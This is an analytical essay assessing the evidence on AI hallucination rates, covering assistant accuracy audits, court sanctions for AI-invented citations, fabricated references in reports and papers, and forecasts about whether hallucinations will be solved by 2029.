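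Asking each question once also can't distinguish an assistant that is always wrong on a tenth of the questions from one that is wrong a tenth of the time on every question. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the second is easier to fix, because a system can ask the model several times and compare the answers, as semantic entropy does. That works if the variation comes from the model. If the answers vary because the search finds different pages on different days, ten attempts on the same day could all produce the same mistake.

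Asking five models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks could yield 7,700 answers. With so few questions, one that a model always got wrong would add about 4.5 percentage points to its error rate. The design is therefore much better for measuring consistency than for estimating how often assistants are wrong in general.

In a harder test that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims the reporters were about to debunk, then asked again after publishing their own fact check. In five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. These figures don't give an error rate, because Full Fact counts a mistake shared by several models once and doesn't state how many questions it asked.

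About four fifths of the errors made before the fact checks were published involved misidentified pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, all described a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, but answered correctly once the fact check was online. After other fact checks were published, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of the Earth as genuine, and Grok replaced a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, with the claim that he wasn't the mayor.

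Search can find a correction only after somebody has published it. Until then, an assistant that can't verify a picture should say so and abstain.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a programming interface that ordinary users don't see. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. If a model couldn't open a link, its answer is poor evidence of how well it recognises fake pictures, but a confident description of a picture it hadn't seen would still be made up. Google reported that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims. However, Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could probably draw on fact checks published since the original test.

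### Voting, health and money

AI summaries in web search reach far more people than most chatbots do. Google says its AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The EBU and BBC considered testing AI Overviews in 2025, but found that Google often didn't show one for news questions.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising NPR's account of the results, reports that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

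Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products (AI Overviews, Google's AI Mode, Gemini and Perplexity) averaged about 7%, assuming all seven received the same number of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Google's summaries did better here than in the propaganda test, possibly because of the pages they summarise. A search for a registration deadline usually leads to an official website, while a search for new propaganda may lead to the people spreading it.

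Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions to six AI tools. Google's AI Overviews gave better answers than Gemini, also a Google product, on health, diet and legal questions, while Gemini did better on money, travel and consumer rights. This supports the view that a product's design affects its accuracy, but the test was too small to show how often either product gives dangerous medical advice.

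The assistants did badly on money questions. Which? gave them accuracy scores ranging from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. When the testers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. Checking the banks' websites again could correct the rates, but catching an invented product requires checking that it exists. In September 2026, Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. The headline describes these failures as wrong answers, but they could include refusals, which are much less likely to cost anybody money.

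### Why audits and benchmarks disagree

In 2025, GPT-5 with search answered 95% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, while journalists found significant inaccuracies in a fifth of AI assistants' answers about the news. Part of the gap arises because SimpleQA tests one short fact per question, whereas the journalists checked everything in each reply, and a long reply has more chances to include an error.

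SimpleQA also leaves out facts that change, so it can't detect the outdated answers about Popes and deadlines that audits keep finding. A model can know more stable facts and still make these errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable models had the highest published accuracy on AA-Omniscience in late 2026, yet Claude had the worst record in the audit of voting questions. The audit may have used a different Claude model, or one that searched too rarely. Either problem would matter to voters, because they get whatever model and search settings the product uses by default.

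Delay also explains some of the differences between audit results and benchmark scores. The EBU and BBC tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 and published their results in October, when free users already had GPT-5. Audits therefore tend to describe assistants that are a generation old, while benchmark scores for the newest model describe one that many people don't yet use.

Disagreement between human judges limits how low an error rate audits can measure. To confirm a rate below one error in 5,000, judges would have to check about 15,000 claims. At the pace of the two students who checked claims for HalluHard, ten people could do this in a little over three weeks. But those students disagreed on 7.5% of their judgements, which is 375 times the one-in-5,000 error rate.

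## Invented sources in court filings and published reports

Audits measure how often an assistant is wrong, but a wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody relies on it. Researchers have found more than 2,300 court cases involving invented material, mostly citations of precedents that don't exist. Consultants and scientists have also published invented references. The number of such court cases rose steeply in 2025 and may have begun to fall in 2026. That number also depends on how many people use the models and how carefully anyone checks, so it is a poor measure of how often models make mistakes.

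### The database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A case qualifies if a court found or implied that a party relied on such material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. The database leaves out fakes that no court noticed, and many of its entries record only a warning.

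A tracker had identified 1,598 cases worldwide by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, though Voss describes these as US cases. American Legal Blogger (2026) gives 1,598 as the worldwide total on 9 June, while UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the US total at 1,058 at the start of that month. Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, reported 212 cases worldwide in July 2025, which matches the earlier figure.

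With counts from Cronkite News (2025) for October 2025, from the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) for October 2026, and from Robert for November, the totals are:

| Date | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 212 | – |
| October 2025 | 486 | 324 |
| June 2026 | 1,598 | 1,058 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 | – |

People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases, and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill AI's count, the lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. A few cases involve the people who decide disputes. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

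The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered".

Part of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. The four quarterly figures total 1,390, so about 940 of the 2,334 cases must date from before 2026. In late December 2025, the database held only about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Cases added since then have raised the pre-2026 total by about a third. A similar increase would lift the figure for the third quarter of 2026 above the first quarter's current figure.

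The database's growth rate is better evidence of a real decline. It gained about six cases a day between early May and 9 June 2026, but only three or four a day between 10 October and late November. Charlotin may also have spent less time looking for cases.

### From an AI outline to a $10,000 fine

In March 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the lawyer's office had a policy against using AI for legal research or drafting, but used it to outline the arguments for this appeal. Staff then searched Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, and found few cases that supported the outline.

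They turned to ordinary search engines and found what looked like genuine legal analysis. They copied citations and some of the wording into the brief, and nobody checked the cases in Westlaw or Lexis before the lawyer filed it. It is unclear from this account whether the invented material came from a chatbot, an AI summary in the search results, or a web page that someone else had written with AI.

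An Oregon court found at least 15 citations of invented cases and at least nine false quotations in a lawyer's brief, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026). The previous December, the same court had set fines of $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation, which would have brought the total to at least $16,500. The court capped the fine at $10,000 because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail, adopted new procedures and responded before the court set those amounts, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026).

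The staff found little support for the argument in two databases of real cases, which was a clear warning. A research tool that also reported little support would have helped them more than one that invented sources.

Courts punish dishonesty about the errors more severely than the errors themselves. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case, two lawyers passed off invented cases as typing errors, and one of them told the judges three times that nobody had used AI. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It wrote that a prompt admission and apology might have earned them a lighter penalty.

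The largest US penalty in the database is $110,204, imposed on two lawyers in an Oregon dispute over a winery. Most of it covers the other side's legal fees, and $15,500 is a fine for the 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. The judge added the fees because a lawyer who knows the fine for a fake citation might decide that the time saved is worth the risk.

### When the AI company is liable

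In these cases the user, not the company that made the model, pays for the error. This weakens Kurzweil's argument that the threat of liability will push large companies to prevent errors. A German ruling from May 2026 gives the argument more support.

Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the pages Google cited made that connection. The publishers complained on 2 February by lawyer's letter and email, and later through Google's online form, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They then went to court.

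Under earlier German case law, a search engine that lists other people's pages is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. On 28 May the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable, because an AI Overview combines its sources into new claims and is therefore Google's own statement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the older rule protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them. The court did not consider AI Overviews necessary in that way.

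Google argued that users could check the linked pages. The court rejected this argument because the AI overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. It also found that Google could have compared the overview with its sources, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The ruling is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, and it was not final when Google commented in June. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under other German laws, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich court's reasoning helps people and companies defamed by an AI answer more than it helps a user who loses money because of a wrong savings rate.

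If the ruling stands, Google will have a strong reason to check AI Overviews against their sources, but deleting every unsupported claim would remove many correct answers. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. About half of all the overviews were therefore correct but unsupported, and a strict check would remove them unless Google found better sources.

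### Consultants' reports and scientific papers

Deloitte, KPMG and EY, three of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, have all published reports with invented references. According to Voss, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the government a partial refund in October 2025 for a report that contained made-up academic citations and an invented quotation. The report had cost about A$440,000. Chang writes that Deloitte had to refund the whole amount, but seems to have mistaken the price for the refund. Voss doesn't say how much Deloitte returned.

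Deloitte had used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but the problem continued into 2026. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had checked 45 citations in a KPMG report on AI agents and found that only five pointed correctly to their source. Some of the other 40 were misleading or too vague to verify rather than invented. KPMG took the report down, and EY withdrew one of its own over false footnotes, according to Chang.

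GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and three reports don't show how common they are. Scientific papers provide a much larger sample. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. The number of nonexistent references rose sharply after researchers began to use language models widely, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932.

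That is about one in 750 of the references examined. The share in papers from 2025 must be higher, because the sample also includes earlier papers. Invented references were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

These papers reflect the models that researchers used in 2025 or earlier. Queen and Zou found that newer models rarely invent references when asked for a literature review, so the share may fall. But the invented references already in print won't disappear by themselves. Yin warns that people and AI systems draw on the published literature, so a model with search could find an invented reference in a real paper and repeat it.

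### Why counts can rise while error rates fall

The number of recorded cases depends on how often people use AI, how often it makes an error, how often the user misses the error, and how often somebody else catches and records it. If errors per use fall fivefold while use grows tenfold, the number of errors doubles. The count of court cases can therefore rise while the models improve, even if nothing else changes.

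AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain the fifteenfold rise in US cases involving lawyers between 2024 and 2025, although each person may have used AI much more often. Better detection probably explains part of the rise, since judges had learned to look for fake citations and Charlotin had begun to collect the decisions.

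Detection is still incomplete. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers replied to the brief without pointing out its two invented cases. In a Kansas case, Charlotin's checking software found at least two hallucinations in a brief, although the court hadn't established whether it contained any. If more courts adopt such software, the count could rise again even if the models don't change.

Nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI, so an error rate can't be calculated. Even if all 1,492 US cases had been in federal courts, they would equal only about 0.2% of the 633,000 civil cases pending there in 2025. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) considers a similar argument, that the cases are "just a drop in the ocean".

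Courts also rule on errors made by older models. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments about the *LNU* brief in October 2025 and sanctioned the lawyers in June 2026, so the model that made the errors was at least eight months old by then. In January 2026 a Michigan court was still considering a legal analysis that a litigant had produced with GPT-4o.

Many of the people involved probably use free models. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), points out that most US cases involve people without a lawyer, who depend on free or cheap tools. The database can't show how many cases this explains, because courts often don't learn which tool a party used. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and in 30 to 40 of those, the tool was a product sold to the legal profession.

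An experiment gives better evidence about free models, and its result is less encouraging than Charlotin's explanation for the decline. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early versions of GPT-4o hallucinated much less often than GPT-3.5, but the rate then rose by a statistically significant amount, to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

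If that rate applies to each citation and errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation (1 − 0.9343^20). Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gave them more chances to be wrong. OpenAI has replaced its free models since then, so the figure may be out of date.

Invented cases are the most notorious of these errors and the easiest to catch. Liu and colleagues planted errors in old legal briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web. It found every nonexistent case and 84% of the passages that misrepresented a real one, but only 18% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. With existing technology, a chatbot could therefore eliminate most invented cases by looking up every case before citing it.

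The remaining errors would be harder to notice. In February 2026 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The Ninth Circuit considers misstatements of real cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because a reader has to study the source to find them. Some of the decline in recorded cases could therefore be due to errors becoming harder to notice.

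### Whether people check a reliable assistant less

Better models could also make users less careful, which could cancel out the gain in accuracy. Suppose a model gets 10% of its citations wrong and its user catches 90% of the errors. One citation in 100 is then wrong in the final document. If a newer model gets only 2% wrong but the user, having seen few mistakes, now catches only half of them, one citation in 100 is still wrong.

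Measuring the size of this effect would take an experiment in which researchers give people assistants with different error rates and record how often they check the answers. A March 2026 paper described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) found that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That suggests supervision matters a good deal, but it doesn't show how people respond when errors become rarer.

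Seeing an error doesn't always make people more careful. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited a made-up precedent, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Some users don't check AI output at all, so a better model can't make them less careful. The two lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* told the court that they didn't normally verify the citations in briefs their staff had written. If a better model halved the number of invented cases in those drafts, it would also halve the number the lawyers filed.

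## Earlier forecasts and what experts expect

Between 2023 and 2025, several heads of AI companies predicted that hallucinations would soon fade, or claimed that they already had. Their dates have all passed, and although models improved, none of them got the timing right. Kurzweil has allowed more time. His own record is harder to judge, and published scores for his earlier predictions range from 7% to 94%.

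### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in New Delhi who uses AI systems to invent recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about hallucinations. Altman said it would take "a year and a half, two years", or until June 2025 at the latest, to get the problem to "a much, much better place", and that by then "we won't still talk about these", as O'Brien (2023) reports in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*.

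Models did get better in that time. Early versions of GPT-4o, for example, invented legal citations much less often than GPT-3.5. But people were still talking about hallucinations. The EBU and BBC finished testing assistants almost exactly two years after Altman spoke, and journalists found significant factual problems in 20% of ChatGPT's news answers. Three months later, OpenAI's own researchers published a paper on why language models hallucinate. Altman had an obvious interest in telling customers that ChatGPT would soon be reliable, though he also told the same audience that he probably trusted its answers less than anybody on Earth.

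Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable". She argued that language models only ever make things up, so any correct output is correct by chance. This is hard to reconcile with a model that answers 79% of AA-Omniscience's expert questions correctly, or with the internal features that respond differently to known and unknown names. Her prediction that improved models would fail on more obscure points, where readers are less likely to notice, has held up better. The errors in legal briefs seem to be getting more obscure. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said only that models would get things wrong at "some rate". That is compatible with Kurzweil's forecast, since the rate could be very low.

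In the boldest forecast from 2023, LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, reportedly bet Gary Marcus that hallucinations would go away in three months. The account comes from Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, as reported in The Jakarta Post's *Generative AI too flawed to be transformative* (2025).

In April 2024, Raza Habib of Humanloop said that hallucinations would be solvable "within a year". He argued that models are well calibrated after pretraining and lose that calibration only when developers train them on human preferences, so developers would just have to preserve what the models had already learned. Habib's start-up worked on training methods, so he stood to gain if customers believed him. He also thought that products could be useful without a solution if their designers allowed for errors, as Royle (2024) reports in *AI hallucinations will be solvable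 within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*.

Habib's diagnosis agrees with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, but his date was too early. A year after he spoke, OpenAI released o4-mini, which got 75% of SimpleQA's questions wrong. Later in 2025, researchers published rewards that partly restore calibration, and tested them on small models. Habib missed by a few months if "solvable" meant only that somebody would find a promising method, but by much more if it meant that users would notice the improvement.

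In October 2024 Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that the hallucination problem had "pretty much been solved" over the previous 18 months, and that people could "basically trust the answer" from a chatbot built on a leading model (Slashdot, *AI 'Bubble' Will Burst 99% of Players, Says Baidu CEO*, 2024). That same month, GPT-4o got 61% of SimpleQA wrong. OpenAI had chosen those questions for their difficulty, so the BBC's test two months later is a fairer check of his claim. It found significant inaccuracies in 31% of news answers.

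Neither test included Baidu's model, Ernie, which handled more than 1.5 billion calls a day, according to KrASIA's *Baidu is all-in on AI, but Sora-style advances remain premature*. Li credited retrieval-augmented generation with curbing hallucinations. This technique removes most errors from short answers, but not from long ones.

Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Agents of action* that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate". This was a safer forecast, because without a number it could hardly be wrong. In December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and a year later Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly. AI answers about the news improved much less, if at all, between the BBC's two tests.

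Altman, Habib, Li and Suleyman all had AI products or services to sell, which may have made them too optimistic. But people with nothing to sell make the same mistake. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated progress in AI. It adds that people who publish near-term forecasts are more likely to expect a lot from AI in that period.

These missed forecasts are only weak evidence against Kurzweil's 2029 date. The four men each allowed two years at most, while Kurzweil's date was about four years away when he spoke in Barcelona. Error rates on AA-Omniscience also fell fastest in the second half of 2026, after all four men's dates had passed. A forecast of "by the end of 2026" would look much better today, at least on closed-book tests.

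### Kurzweil's own record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he scored 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often quote.

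Other people have scored the same book, or lists of his predictions, and reached very different results:

| Scorer | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
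| Volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | – |

The volunteers' scores for 2009 come from Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, and those for 2019 from a follow-up reported on Slashdot. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) gives Kurzweil's January tally. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Luu checked an old version of the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for the 86%, so Luu's 7% doesn't cover the same 147 items.

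Some of the spread comes from how the scorers divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in January 2010 and 147 in the same book that October. The number he rated as partially correct rose from 3 to 17, and his score fell by eight points, although the world had hardly changed.

Lateness explains less of the gap between the two scores than one might expect. Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it was only a few years away from coming true. Armstrong's instructions also allowed two extra years, until 2011, yet Kurzweil's score was still less than half the one he had given himself.

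Most of the gap seems to come from words such as "common". Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He rated this as true because people carried phones and music players in their pockets and some wore small iPods as pins. He also defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by arguing that most image sensors already used them. IEEE Spectrum called such chips a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015. When critics objected that hardly anyone had a display that projects images onto the eye, Kurzweil replied that he had never said such displays would be common, and that some existed.

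By that last standard, his forecast about hallucinations may already have come true. Gemini 4 Carbon gets only 1% to 2% of AA-Omniscience's questions wrong, so at least one model seldom makes things up when answering short questions. Armstrong's volunteers would presumably not accept one cautious model as enough if hundreds of millions of people were still getting invented quotations from others. If Kurzweil again allows himself a few years' grace, he could count the forecast as correct even if it came true in 2031.

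Strict scoring can also be unfair. Readers who take a vague prediction literally tend to mark it false, and the volunteers may not have known about every product on sale. The predictions were also specific, and most specific claims written at random would be false. Armstrong concluded that even 30% would be much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right.

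Kurzweil's record also varies by subject. His 2019 forecasts did badly on virtual reality, where he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images convincing enough to make the other person seem present. His software forecasts have done better. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. A reader commenting on Armstrong's assessment noted in 2020 that speech recognition and translation apps had also arrived in time for 2019, though only in the last few years before it. Because hallucination is a software problem, his software record is more relevant here, and it is more encouraging than his overall scores.

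Luu objects to Kurzweil's method as well as his results. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a year. Luu puts the actual rise in the United States at about 0.2 years per year, with no sign of acceleration. In his view, Kurzweil extended a curve without asking what was driving it, and rounded the figures up to fit. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's inference that cheaper computing will lead to fewer hallucinations.

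### Signs to check before 2029

A reader of Marcus's newsletter raised a different objection, that Kurzweil names no signs to look for before his final date, so nobody can prove him wrong until then. The reader wanted to know, for example, what Kurzweil expected to see in 2026.

This objection holds for hallucinations, because Kurzweil has given no error rate for 2027 or 2028. It is otherwise slightly unfair, since anyone can check the price of computation in any year, and in June 2026 he named robotics and physics as gaps still to close.

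Other forecasters have taken a greater risk of being proved wrong. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the scenario "AI 2027", wrote a year-by-year account of the period up to 2026, which readers could check as each year passed. He expected developers to spend more than $100 million on training a model in 2023, and they did. He expected the dispute between the United States and China over chips in 2024, but it happened two years earlier, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

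Kurzweil gave no milestones, but they can be estimated from measured trends. If the error rate of the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience keeps halving about every seven months, it should be about 4% at the end of 2027 and just over 1% at the end of 2028. An error rate of 8% in December 2027 would mean that progress had slowed to less than half its recent pace.

Long answers with citations need a separate milestone. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 30% of HalluHard in late 2025. To get down to 1% by the end of 2029, the best models would have to halve their failure rate about every ten months, reaching roughly 5% at the end of 2027. To get down to one failure in 5,000, they would have to halve it every four or five months. Tracking progress toward either target requires somebody to keep running the same test, and companies tend to replace tests once models do well on them.

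### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best survey of researchers on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. A panel of 24 researchers wrote its report on the future of the field between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 others answered the survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved (AAAI, 2025).

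The survey didn't define "soon" or "solved", so respondents could have disagreed because they expected a solution in 2029, or because they expected errors to become rare but never vanish. Some respondents rejected the idea of "solving" factuality and wanted the field to concentrate on reducing risk. The answers also predate GPT-5.

Asked how to make models more factual, 73% of respondents rated research on new neural network designs as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external tools for checking facts. The six approaches they were asked about did not include more memory, Kurzweil's favourite remedy. Most of the measured progress since the survey has come from larger or better-trained models of the familiar kind, so the respondents may have been too pessimistic in wanting new designs, though their support for checking tools looks sound.

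No 2026 survey seems to repeat the question. Smith's (2026) summary of AAAI's panel discussion on the factuality chapter, in *AAAI presidential panel*, still describes preventing false outputs as "AI's toughest problem" but reports no new figures.

On Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, traders estimate the chance that hallucinations will be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2028. Their estimate fell from 58% in November 2024 to 40% in February 2026 (*Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*). The fall may reflect the shorter time left, and it came before the large improvements of late 2026.

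The question's outcome depends heavily on definitions. Its author will judge the whole product, including search. In one comment, he proposed answering "yes" if a reputable article reports that hallucinations have fallen by 95% or more. In another, he said the answer would be "no" if he could copy a suitable prompt and get a hallucination himself. A model could easily meet the first standard but fail the second.

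A question about OpenAI has a much clearer rule. It resolves yes if the company releases a leading model before 2027 that, without using the internet, declines at least five SimpleQA questions for each one it gets wrong. That means a hallucination rate of at most one in six, or about 17%. GPT-5 with extended reasoning declined one question for every eight it got wrong, a rate of 89%. In December 2025, traders put the chance of a qualifying release at 51% (Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model*). A few months later, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on a different test, AA-Omniscience. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% on that test, well below the 17% limit, but the question covers only OpenAI models and SimpleQA.

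The closest match to Kurzweil's forecast is Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems*. It counts only inventions "completely detached from reality", such as a citation of a book that doesn't exist, and leaves out ordinary mistakes. "Regularly" means often enough to matter. Traders gave a 61% chance that the best systems would still do this at the start of 2027 and a 42% chance at the start of 2030, so they thought Kurzweil was slightly more likely than not to be right in this sense. Only six people had traded, so the figures are little more than a few people's opinions.

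Kurzweil's 2029 deadline for hallucinations derives from his date for human-level AI, which no longer looks unusual. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, less than a year after Kurzweil's date.

### What the current positions imply for 2029

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", expects even faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An AI that can do that presumably makes fewer factual errors than the experts, so Kurzweil's prediction would come true before 2029.

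Even the weaker forecast would leave about two years for automated researchers to work on remedies. They could test thousands of rewards for abstaining, where human groups have tested a handful, and could do so on large models as well as small ones. Speed would help less with questions that no program can grade. Somebody still has to establish what is true to check whether a 20-page report is accurate, and an automated researcher that relies on another model's judgement may train models to share that model's mistakes.

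If people still direct most AI research at the end of 2027, the project's forecast will have been wrong about the date. Its forecasters have already changed their minds a good deal. Before this update, even the one who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Even if AI does take over the research, hallucinations may not decline any faster. If error rates in long answers keep falling at the old pace, then a shortage of researchers wasn't what held the remedies back.

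Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If hallucinations follow this pattern, by 2029 errors will be very rare in mathematics, much programming and short factual answers, but still fairly common in advice, analysis and long reports. The results for search already show this pattern, with few errors on SimpleQA and many on HalluHard.

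They also think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. A hospital or court may keep using an old model, or one without a checking step, for years after something better is available. Kurzweil's prediction could then hold for the best systems in 2029 but not for the ones most people use. Their view would be weaker if error rates on a test of long, open-ended answers fell as fast as they have on AA-Omniscience, and audits of everyday products then showed a similar fall within a year or so.

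Marcus is the most sceptical. In May 2026, a year after a claim that OpenAI's o3 was already AGI, he sarcastically congratulated the model on a "hallucination-free year" (Marcus, 2026). In September he argued that models still make things up in ways that people usually don't. He doubts that training on ever more data will be enough, and favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit logic.

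Marcus's point about the kind of error matters for any comparison with experts. A tired librarian may give the wrong year for a book but will hardly ever invent a book. A model that made as many mistakes as the librarian would still be harder to trust if half of them were invented books. The invented quotations and savings accounts in recent audits support Marcus, although the decline in made-up references since 2023 counts against him.

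A direct test would be to give the same research tasks to professionals and AI systems, and have judges who don't know who did the work count invented claims separately from slips. If the AI systems invented claims no more often than the professionals did, Marcus would be wrong about those systems, but he might not have to concede his larger argument. A model that passes because a proof checker or a database vets its claims is fairly close to the combination he recommends. Kurzweil, who proposed checking answers against a search engine, would also count that result as a success.
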